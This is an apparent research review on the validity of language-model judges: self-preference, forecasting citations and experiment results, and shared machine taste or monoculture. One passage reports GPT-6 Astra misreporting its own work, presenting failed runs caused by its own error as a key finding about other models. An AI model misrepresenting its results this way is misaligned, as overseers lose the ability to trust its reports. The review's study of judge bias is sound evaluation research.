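Self-preference is a machine judge's tendency to rate its own output, or machine-written output in general, higher than it deserves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognize and favor their own text. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini, Wataoka and colleagues offered a different explanation that year, which is that judges favor text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

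Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training creates this taste for predictable text. They measured a story's predictability by its average surprise,

*s* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ*)

where *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability that a model gives to each successive word or word fragment, and *n* is their number. Training made stories by OLMo-2 7% to 9% less surprising to an outside model, and stories by Zephyr 24% to 25% less. Yet when these models judged which story was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point on the best estimates. The data allow for growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Each model judged only the other family's stories, so the experiment tests one possible cause of self-preference rather than self-preference itself.

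**Matched papers by people and AI.** Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, took 100 human papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had an automated system write a paper from the keywords of each. The current version of their study uses three reviewers from 2026:

| AI reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Pairs won by human / AI paper |
|---|---|---|---|
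| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% / 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% / 42% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% / 43% |

DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers, but GPT-5.5 favored them most, so this looks more like a preference for machine-written papers in general than for a model's own work. Style may partly explain it. When a language model polished 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6.

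The scores alone can't show that the preference is unfair, because the AI papers might have been better. One reason to doubt this is that the system that wrote them predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, though it capped the improvements it claimed. Li and colleagues asked 13 people with advanced training in computer science to compare 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written the papers. The participants preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%.

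This check is weaker than it looks, since the 15 pairs were those on which the AI reviewers' scores most favored the AI paper. Noisy reviewers make mistakes in both directions, so choosing the largest gaps in one direction also selects for mistakes in that direction. The percentages represent 17 judgments against 10, with three ties, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The check casts doubt on the largest gaps but doesn't show how people would judge the other 85 pairs, as a random sample would have.

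**Better human work.** An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by asking a model to compare its own work with human work known to be better. Tasks from the research group Epoch AI could supply such pairs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If Epoch's grading is right and a model preferred its own output to an employee's work that met the standard, the quality of the work could not explain the choice.

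Such a preference could still have more than one cause. A model may favor work because it recognizes its own style, or it may miss a flaw for the same reason that it made the flaw. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier Epoch test that gives an example of the second problem. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge with that blind spot would probably overrate any report that made the same mistake, whoever wrote it.

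Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models were no less prone to self-preference, and could be more so. Position bias, by contrast, generally falls as judges improve.

### Separating bias from quality

Suppose two models each judge stories by both, and give these average scores:

| | Stories by model A | Stories by model B |
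|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 6 |

Judge A rates its own stories two points above judge B's, and judge B also rates A's stories higher, by one point. If both judges favor themselves equally, the bias is half a point and A's stories are 1.5 points better in the judges' shared view. The study of self- and other-labels applied a similar correction to ten judges. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After the researchers controlled for quality and allowed the bias to vary by judge, they found no significant self-preference on any criterion.

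That correction can't detect a preference that all the judges share. If every model gives machine-written stories an extra point, the calculation counts that point as quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has the same weakness because it uses other language models' scores as the standard for evaluating a judge. To detect a shared preference, an evaluator needs blinded human verdicts or work whose relative quality is already known.

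When a question has a correct answer, a judge's preference can be checked against it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes using such questions to distinguish harmful self-preference from cases in which a model's own answer really is better. Even then, a judge that picks its own wrong answer may simply have found the question hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer by a similarly capable model. If the rates were 40% and 33%, only the seven-point difference would count as self-preference.

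When there are no correct answers, matching on human scores can partly substitute for them. Li and colleagues paired human-written papers about the risks and failures of AI with papers proposing new methods that had received the same human review score. The AI reviewers scored the papers about risks and failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. The match is imperfect because different people had reviewed the two papers in each pair, but this gap is better evidence of bias than an unadjusted difference between topics. The foundation could use the same design to check whether its model undervalues proposals to replicate earlier work.

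### What a passed test leaves open

A program that ranks stories by word count would pass many of these tests. Its choice would not depend on the order of the stories, the author's name or the wording of the question, and it would rank a complete story above the same story without its ending. It would fail tests that use padded or scrambled text. Checks for repetition and coherent sentences could fix both faults, but the program would still rank a dull story and a moving one of the same length equally.

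Tests with planted damage mostly compare sound work with broken work, but the foundation also has to choose between sound proposals. A judge can do the first task and fail at the second, as the AI reviewers did when they distinguished accepted conference papers from rejected ones but not talks from posters. The evaluator's taste also limits the tests, because the evaluator has to decide which alterations make a story worse. An evaluator who thinks every story needs a clear ending will mark a judge wrong for preferring an ambiguous one, though many experienced readers might agree with the judge.

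Failing a clear test is good reason to reject a judge or correct the fault. Passing rules out the faults the evaluator thought to test for, but evidence of good taste has to come from the judge's choices between two intact works.

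## Do the judgments predict what happens later?

One way to test a judge's choices between sound pieces of work is to compare them with what happens later. Some outcomes, such as citations, prizes, sales and acceptance by a leading journal, depend on reception, meaning how other people respond to the work. Others depend on execution, meaning what happens when someone carries out the idea. For example, whether a new method beats the old one on a test doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

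Research ideas can be evaluated by experimental results as well as by their reception. No experiment can show that a story works apart from its effect on readers, so for fiction, predictive validity always means predicting what other readers will do.

### Forecasting citations

Tong and colleagues ran the largest test of reception. Their trained model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which has more citations. They trained it on 720,341 pairs of papers posted on arXiv up to 2024. In each pair, one paper was ahead by at least 8 citations and 30%. The main test used wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. A judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right paper both times, so coin flips would score 25% and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

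| Judge | Main test (1,000 pairs) | Papers from 2025 (904 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| Scientific Judge, 4B | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Scientific Judge, 30B | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | not tested |

The larger trained judge beat GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse in physics (77.4% against 81.2%). Training on citations brought a fairly small open model to the level of a leading general-purpose one, but not clearly past it. Some of the improvement from training is just greater consistency. Training raised the smallest model's score from 5.3% to 61.9%. The starting score is far below what coin flips would score, which means the model nearly always contradicted itself when the order of a pair changed.

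The wide gaps make these percentages higher than they would be on typical pairs. In another test, the 30B judge had to say which of two machine-learning conference submissions had the higher review score. It was right on 88.5% of 611 pairs, but those pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings. If the judge's preferences and the ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 between them is enough to get about 89% of such pairs right, but only about 65% of pairs drawn at random. Few pairs among the foundation's 200 proposals are as far apart as the ones in the test.

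Some of what the judge learned carries over between fields. A 30B version trained only on computer science scored 70.9% in physics and 83.3% in mathematics, up from 64.4% and 79.9% before training. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the judge trained on all the arXiv fields scored 70.6%, up from 65.0%. That gain is only nine pairs, and the citation counts within pairs were even further apart. There is little evidence yet that the training helps in biology.

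### Training data, fame and fashion

A language model's prediction is weak evidence of good judgment if its training data included the outcome. A model released in 2025 may have been trained on hundreds of papers that cite a famous article from 2020. If it then predicts that the article will be influential, the prediction is partly recall. Evaluators call this problem contamination.

The safest remedy is to test a model on work that appeared after its release. Tong and colleagues did this with papers from September to December 2025, which came out after both Qwen3 models. The 30B judge scored 81.4% on those 194 pairs, compared with 83.4% on papers from January to July. The small drop could be chance, so memory of the papers explains little of the result. GPT-5.4's score could still reflect memory of the papers, because nobody ran it on the 2025 papers.

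Famous names and popular topics could also inflate the judge's accuracy. To limit their effect, Tong and colleagues made 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer scientist as an author, and 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both sets, so the judge learned more than which people and topics are popular. However, the gain doesn't show how much the untrained model already relied on fame, and two papers by one professor can have very different co-authors.

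One of the judge's correct predictions shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The judge chose a paper on an optimization method, posted in July 2025, over one on generating training data because optimization methods stay useful for longer. That reason is sensible, but several of the winning paper's authors also developed Qwen, a widely used family of models, and that connection probably brought the paper many readers regardless of the method's merits.

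Fashion is even harder to remove, because citations partly measure it. Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about seven to 19 months old. Citations that early mostly come from people who were already working on the same subject. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

### How much of success anyone could predict

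One experiment suggests that even a perfect judge of quality would often fail to predict success. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported on an online music market they had built, where about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

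The eight worlds produced different hits, so success did not depend only on the songs. Songs that did best among the independent listeners rarely did badly in the worlds, and the least popular rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another. Success was also more unequal in the worlds than among the independent listeners. Both the unpredictability and the inequality grew when the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the leaders easier to find.

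The reasoning behind the reliability ceiling also applies here, with each world as a noisy rater of the songs. If success in two worlds correlates at 0.50, a judge that captured exactly what the worlds had in common would correlate with success in one of them at √0.50, or about 0.71. A judge could exceed this only by using information about that particular world, such as its early downloads. Citations come from a single world that nobody can rerun, so their ceiling is unknown. Scientists read more carefully than teenagers choose songs, and they cite papers for practical reasons. But they also see what others have cited, and search engines often put highly cited papers first.

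A song can also do well in every world for reasons other than quality. If one band had already been famous, its song would probably have succeeded in all eight worlds, and that success would have been predictable from the band's fame rather than from the song.

### Outcomes known only for accepted work

The foundation will usually see outcomes only for the 20 projects it funds, which can make a good judge look worse than it is. Suppose the model's scores correlate at 0.50 with the later success of all proposals. The scores account for 25% of the variation in success, and other causes account for 75%. If selection halves the spread of the scores, their contribution falls to a quarter of that, 6.25%, while the other causes still contribute 75%. The scores now account for 6.25/81.25, or 7.7%, of the variation among funded projects. The correlation is the square root of that, about 0.28.

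In general, if *r* is the correlation among all proposals and *u* is the spread of scores among accepted proposals divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation among the accepted ones is

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

If the scores follow a bell curve, funding the top 20 of 200 projects cuts the spread of scores to about 41% of its original size, and the correlation falls to 0.23. With only 20 projects, the 95% confidence interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.24 to 0.61. The foundation might well conclude that its model was useless, even though the model had not become any worse.

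Selection can also make one judge look better than another that is equally good. Suppose the reviewers' scores and the model's each correlate at 0.50 with success and at 0.30 with each other, and the foundation funds the tenth of projects that the reviewers scored highest. Among the funded projects, the reviewers' scores will correlate with success at 0.23 and the model's at 0.44, because selection removes most of the variation in the reviewers' scores but leaves most of the variation in the model's.

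A similar problem affects one of the few direct comparisons between human and machine reviewers. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open models review papers whose human reviews are public, then compared both sets of scores with the papers' citations after five years. Human scores correlated with citations at 0.14, and the best model's, gpt-oss-120b, at 0.21. If two papers were chosen at random, the one with the higher human score would be the more cited about 54% of the time, and the one with the higher model score about 57% of the time.

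The model's advantage is doubtful because of how the sample was chosen. Akella and colleagues say it contained highly cited papers that reviewers had rated either well or poorly, and less cited papers that reviewers had rated well. They mention no papers with both poor ratings and few citations, which are cases where the reviewers were right. If ratings and citations were unrelated and the four groups were equally large, leaving out that group would create a correlation of −0.5 between them. The omission hurts the human reviewers' results most, because their ratings defined the groups. The models' training data may also have included information about how the papers had fared, since every paper had been out for at least five years.

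To avoid these problems, the foundation would need outcomes for low-scoring proposals. It could follow the rejected applicants who got funding elsewhere, though other funders will have picked the better ones. Funding a few randomly chosen low-ranked proposals would be more informative, and would also help separate a proposal's merit from the effect of the grant.

### Comparing proposals with what a field does next

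A field's later work can also be a standard for judging the ideas that models propose. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. It then compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. This tests what models propose rather than how they judge, but one might expect a model with good judgment to propose some of the ideas that experts chose to pursue.

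The models' proposals seldom matched the human papers. A second language model compared each human paper with the most similar proposals on five points, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and gave rarer matches more weight. The proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. They shared problems and motivations with the human papers far more often than approaches or plans. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals improved the match only slightly.

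The four models released in 2026 may have been trained on some of the papers they were supposed to anticipate, which could have given them an advantage. But the two older models matched more of the human ideas, at 26% of the human level compared with 14% for the newer models. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that contamination has no effect.

Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings, so matching a field's next steps does not show that a model's ideas are good. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 58 for presentation, against 63 for the papers, and 50 for expected success, against 71. The proposals that no human paper resembled averaged 47 for expected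 success. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than opportunities that the field had overlooked.

That conclusion depends on the reviewers' expectations, because nobody carried out the proposals. The reviewers could also often guess the source, since they judged 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers to be the work of AI. The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because researchers tend to publish the projects that worked and drop the rest.

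### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such expectations by having researchers carry out ideas that had already been rated. The ideas were for research on language models. Human experts wrote some of them, a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest, and other experts rated them. Each of 43 researchers chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea within it. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

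| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas fell further on all four measures, and these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

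The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Those who read only the idea often assumed the method would work and rated what would follow if it did. Those who read the finished paper looked at the results, the comparisons with existing methods and the cost of running it. Some AI ideas had also impressed people with plans that were hard to carry out. One proposed to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's output, and another relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. In six of the 24 AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

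The most important result for validating a judge is in an appendix, where overall scores before and after execution correlated across ideas at −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For effectiveness, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02. The experts' initial scores barely predicted which ideas would fare well. The groups are small, and the confidence interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to 0.33. Both sets of scores also contain noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero. A moderate relationship is therefore possible, but the study found no sign of one.

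This weakens the case for validating judges of research ideas against expert panels. GPT-6 Astra agreed with three experts on 72 AI research ideas roughly as well as the experts agreed with one another. If experts cannot tell from a description which ideas will work, a judge that matches them has learned their expectations and may predict success no better than they do. Agreement with experts could still be good evidence about qualities visible in the idea itself, such as whether it repeats earlier work.

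The study covers only ideas about how to prompt language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Newer models may produce ideas whose scores fall less once the ideas are carried out. People also spent fewer hours carrying out the AI ideas (94, against 113 for the human ideas), which might account for some of the fall. The outcome is still a reviewer's score, though it is based on experimental results.

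### Predicting which of two methods works better

Judgments can be checked against benchmark results, which don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that AI conference papers had compared on at least three benchmarks. A judge read a description of each method, with the results removed, and predicted which had won on more of the benchmarks. At least one method in every test pair was newer than the training data of GPT-4.1, the main model.

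In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on one benchmark. They trained models with only 8 billion parameters. Both teams counted an answer as correct only if the judge chose the right method in both orders of presentation.

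| Test | Comparison | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 1,585 pairs | GPT-4.1 with prompting: 52% | 77% |
| Language research, 45 of those pairs | Majority of five experts: 49% | 64% |
| Unpublished projects, 33 pairs | none | 64% |
| Language leaderboards, 869 pairs | GPT-5 with prompting: 61% | 77% |
| Recent leaderboards in other areas, 705 pairs | GPT-5 with prompting: 46% | 46% |

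Wen and colleagues are probably too harsh in describing the prompted models, which included OpenAI's o3, as no better than guessing. Under the two-order rule, coin flips score 25%, and a judge that guesses would score 50% only if it always chose the same member of a pair in both orders. If GPT-4.1's choice changed with the order on a fifth of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean that it was right on 65% of the rest. Consistency may also account for some of the lead of the teams' trained systems.

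The comparison with experts is encouraging but covers only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact gave 27. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair and agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Because the experts agreed little more than chance would predict, a reliability ceiling based on their ratings would have been very low. The system could do better because it learned from results rather than from the experts.

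The 33 unpublished pairs are the cleanest test, since no model could have read about the outcomes. They come from the projects that Si and colleagues commissioned, and each compares a new idea with an existing method. The system got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

A trained system could score well through shortcuts, by learning which kinds of method usually win. Newer methods tend to beat older ones, and papers describe their own method in more detail than its rivals. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won, and that adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea made little difference. The system did somewhat favour longer descriptions. Across 289 other possible shortcuts that a language model suggested, accuracy averaged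 81% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one. The system therefore relies on such cues somewhat, but mostly gets the answer right without them.

Shortcuts could more easily explain the leaderboard results. Mule and colleagues put different methods in the training and test sets but took both from the same leaderboards and years, so a model could learn what tends to win on a particular benchmark. On newer leaderboards from areas such as speech and chemistry, the model that had scored 77% fell to 46%. The version that did best there, at 49%, often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Without further training, it also scored 67% on the conference-paper pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. What these models learn seems to carry over fairly well to other AI research, but much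 less to more distant subjects.

All but the 33 unpublished pairs also compare published methods, so even the losing method had usually succeeded once. The foundation has to deal with ideas that never work at all. These may be easier to spot than the weaker of two good methods, or they may fail for reasons that no paper reports.

More reasoning helps current general-purpose models a little with this kind of question. GPT-5 scored 58% with little reasoning and 61% with a lot. Neither study tested models from the second half of 2026, so the strongest judges now in use could be considerably better at predicting experiments. The unpublished projects would be a good test for them, provided the models were not trained on the papers that have since come out of those projects.

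### Whether a forecaster of reception is a judge of quality

Hume relied on time to remove the influence of fashion and jealousy, but nineteen months of citations are not comparable to the two thousand years that Homer has been admired. Citations are also not independent, because people who cite a paper can see who has already cited it, whereas every judge in Amabile's technique works alone. In the music market, where listeners did not choose independently either, the same songs and the same kind of listeners produced different hits.

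Reception may also be biased against some good work. Akella and colleagues compared review scores with a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its predecessors. Human scores correlated with the index at −0.09 and gpt-oss-120b's at −0.21, so the model marked down disruptive work more than people did. The unusual sample makes these numbers uncertain. But Akella and colleagues point out that citations favor incremental work in busy fields, and a judge trained to predict early citations would favor it too. That would make it a poor choice for a foundation that exists to support neglected subjects.

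A community's reception also doesn't represent the taste of each of its members. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to make 15 choices each between research proposals. Some chose differently from the same pair, especially when each proposal was stronger on a different criterion. Whenever these researchers disagree, a judge that predicts the community's eventual response will be wrong about what some of them prefer.

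Execution has the opposite weakness. Its results don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they often answer a narrower question than the one the foundation is asking. A method can win on three benchmarks and change nothing, while researchers can learn something important from a project that fails to support its hypothesis. Benchmark results are a good standard for feasibility and effectiveness, but they provide little evidence about whether the question was worth asking.

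A judge that forecasts citations well can be trusted to forecast them, which is useful to anyone who wants to know what a field will take up. Whether it also judges quality depends on how it rates work when popularity and soundness differ. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported that findings in psychology and economics that failed to replicate had been cited more than findings that held up. An evaluator could pair a popular finding that failed with a less popular one that held up, using only replications done after the judge's training data ended. A judge that had learned only what attracts attention would tend to prefer the finding that failed.

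## Do machine judges share one taste?

Homogenization of taste is the narrowing of what people select when many decisions follow the same or similar judges. A writer whose story doesn't suit one magazine's machine judge can try other magazines, but if every magazine uses the same judge, or judges with similar preferences, the writer has nowhere else to submit it.

Shared taste among machine judges is a separate problem from the better-known tendency of language models to write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for metaphors about time, and the answers clustered around two images, a river and a weaver. But a model that writes clichés might still prefer an original metaphor when it sees one, so this similarity doesn't establish that models share a taste when they judge.

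### What shared verdicts do to selection

Suppose ten magazines each accept 20% of the stories they receive, and all the stories are equally good. If the magazines judge independently, a story sent to all ten has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of being rejected everywhere, or about 11%. If all ten use the same judge, the chance is 80%. Each magazine still accepts 20% of its stories, and none has made a mistake, since the stories differ only in how well they suit each judge's taste.

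Real judges fall between these extremes. If their scores follow a bell curve, the share of stories that fail everywhere depends on how closely the scores correlate:

| Correlation between any two magazines' scores | Stories that all ten reject |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 1 | 80% |

Human gatekeepers' judgments are also correlated. If reviewers' scores at ten funders correlated at 0.2 to 0.4, as grant reviewers' scores often do, 22% to 33% of proposals would fail at all ten.

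The example fits prizes, reading lists and shortlists, where one work can succeed many times. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the arithmetic changes when the number of places is fixed and each candidate takes only one. If ten magazines each have room for 20 of 1,000 stories, and each story can appear only once, 800 stories go unpublished whether or not the magazines share a judge. Sharing a judge changes which stories those are, because they become the bottom 800 of a single ranking. A writer whose style puts a story there this year will probably be there again next year.

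### How far machine judges agree

The clearest comparison comes from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of literature reviews, which summarize the research on a topic. In the study, 105 people who had written AI papers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew, written by people and by nine AI systems. Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, also judged the drafts. The last column of the table is for Qwen.

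| Quality | Two experts agree | Two machine judges agree | Machine judge and expert agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Structure | 64% | 75% | 60% |
| Research suggestions | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 75% | 61% |

On overall usefulness, experts usually agreed with each other, and the two judges, Qwen and DeepSeek, agreed on 75% of pairs. But Qwen matched the experts only 61% of the time. If DeepSeek also matched them 61% of the time and the two judges erred independently, the judges would agree on about 52% of pairs. Their higher agreement suggests that they share a preference the experts don't have.

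Zhao and colleagues suggest that this preference is for fluent prose and tidy formatting. Based on their ratings, though, much of what the judges share may be a narrower preference for machine-written work, a form of self-preference. The experts ranked human drafts above those of all nine AI systems, while Qwen ranked them eighth out of ten. For the AI systems alone, Qwen's ranking has a 0.97 correlation with the experts'. With the human drafts included, the correlation calculated from the printed ratings is 0.64, though Zhao and colleagues report 0.47.

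The percentages are approximate. Experts could call a tie or reject both drafts, but Qwen had to choose one, and each neutral vote counted as half a match, which pulls the last column towards 50%. All five figures for the experts are multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from only about 36 comparisons. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval around 64% runs from about 48% to 78%, and the judges' apparent lead over the experts on structure could be chance.

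*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) looked for shared preferences among models about what researchers should do next. The study gave eight models the goal and results of a machine-learning project and two directions it could take. The project's own researchers had recommended one direction, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders. The models consistently chose the project's own direction on 45% to 68% of pairs and the other direction on 15% to 36%. The last column below shows what those rates would produce if the models chose independently.

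| Models that consistently chose the other direction | Pairs observed | Pairs expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 7 |
| At least four | 24 | 10 |
| All eight | 3 | 0 |

The models therefore tended to disagree with the authors on the same pairs. For example, where authors wanted to apply a method in practice, several models preferred to test whether it would scale or generalize. Rewording the question made little difference, since between 67% and 80% of these choices stayed the same after three changes to the prompt. When the researchers asked seven of the models to predict what the authors would choose, 73% of the choices stayed the same.

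These choices aren't errors, because the other direction may have been better. In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and went against the authors 39% of the time. On one pair, all five people who chose went against the authors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rephrased every option and checked whether the alternatives were plausible, so its wording may contain cues that other models respond to.

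*Artificial Hivemind* is often cited in this debate, but its evidence about judges concerns their agreement with people, not with one another. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four prompted judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about an answer. Part of this drop is expected, because correlations fall when the ratings hardly vary.

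It does identify a way for a shared preference to spread. If people like two answers equally but a reward model always scores one of them higher, a model trained on those scores will learn to produce that one. If several developers' reward models favored the same answer, all of their products would stop giving the other one.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but usually varied less. Asked what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, people typically differed from the median answer by $75, while at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50. The models varied more than people on a few questions, including how long a government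 may detain an immigrant before deportation, where their median was 90 days, compared with 10 for people. The study tested estimates of quantities, not judgments of creative work, but it shows that models can agree on questions that people answer differently.

### How much agreement is too much

Judges may also agree because some choices are easy. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that a claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expected.

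Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If every question is equally hard and the models err independently, they will both be right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them. Now suppose each model gets 90% right on an easy half of the questions and 30% right on a hard half. Overall accuracy is still 60%, but the models will both be right or both wrong on 70% of the questions, even though neither has influenced the other. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find the extra 18 points of agreement suspicious.

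Jo and colleagues reanalyzed two sets of test results used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one covering 72 models and the other 451. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank sharply and in some cases became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

The estimate also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement disappeared, because any question that all of them missed simply looked hard. It reappeared when they added models from other companies. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the models are independent or that the sample lacks models different enough to reveal what the others share.

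Their experiments used questions with correct answers, and the problem is worse for matters of taste. If every judge prefers the same story, an analyst can label that story an easy choice and miss the shared taste. The figure of ten expected pairs for the research directions, by contrast, exaggerates shared taste if some of the alternatives were better, because it assumes that models are equally likely to disagree with the authors on every pair.

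Comparing machine judges with people on the same items helps with both problems. If a pair is easy for everyone to judge, experts and machine judges should agree about it. On overall usefulness in LitReview Arena, Qwen agreed with the experts much less often than the experts agreed with one another. That is stronger evidence of a separate machine taste than any count of how often models agree among themselves.

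If two judges correlate with the experts' shared view at *r*₁ and *r*₂ and have nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at *r*₁ × *r*₂. For example, two judges that each correlate with the experts' view at 0.78 should correlate with each other at about 0.61. If they correlate at 0.85, they have something in common besides that view.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

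Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can leave everyone worse off even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

Two magazines each publish one of three stories, two good and one weak. They pick in random order. Each magazine has its own reader, who ranks the weak story first 20% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 50% of the time. A shared judge is also available, which never ranks the weak story first and ranks it second or last equally often. The table gives the chance that a magazine publishes the weak story.

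| | Other magazine uses its own reader | Other magazine uses the shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| This magazine uses its own reader | 24% | 27.5% |
| This magazine uses the shared judge | 10% | 25% |

Each magazine does better by adopting the shared judge, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, each publishes the weak story 25% of the time, slightly more than the 24% they started with. This happens because the magazine that picks second has to take the second choice from the ranking the first magazine used, whereas its own reader would have judged the two remaining stories afresh.

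In 2022 Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and others used the term "outcome homogenization" for cases in which the same people succeed or fail everywhere. They warned that monoculture could exclude some people systematically. Different systems can homogenize outcomes if they share components.

Hedden and Raghavan find these worries overstated. They note that the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan describe are modest and occur only under particular conditions. Later work shows that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent methods, the total quality of the people they hire is always at least half of the best possible total, and usually much closer to the best. A magazine can also gain by looking for good stories that the shared judge overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single judge makes discrimination easier to detect and correct.

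They also argue that a shared judge can combine many opinions. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that judged independently hired better people than firms that shared one equally noisy judge, but firms did best when they shared a judge that averaged all the independent opinions. This result assumes that the candidates have one true order of merit. If several tastes are legitimate, averaging them and applying the result everywhere is what a pluralist fears, because every magazine could reject a story that a minority loves.

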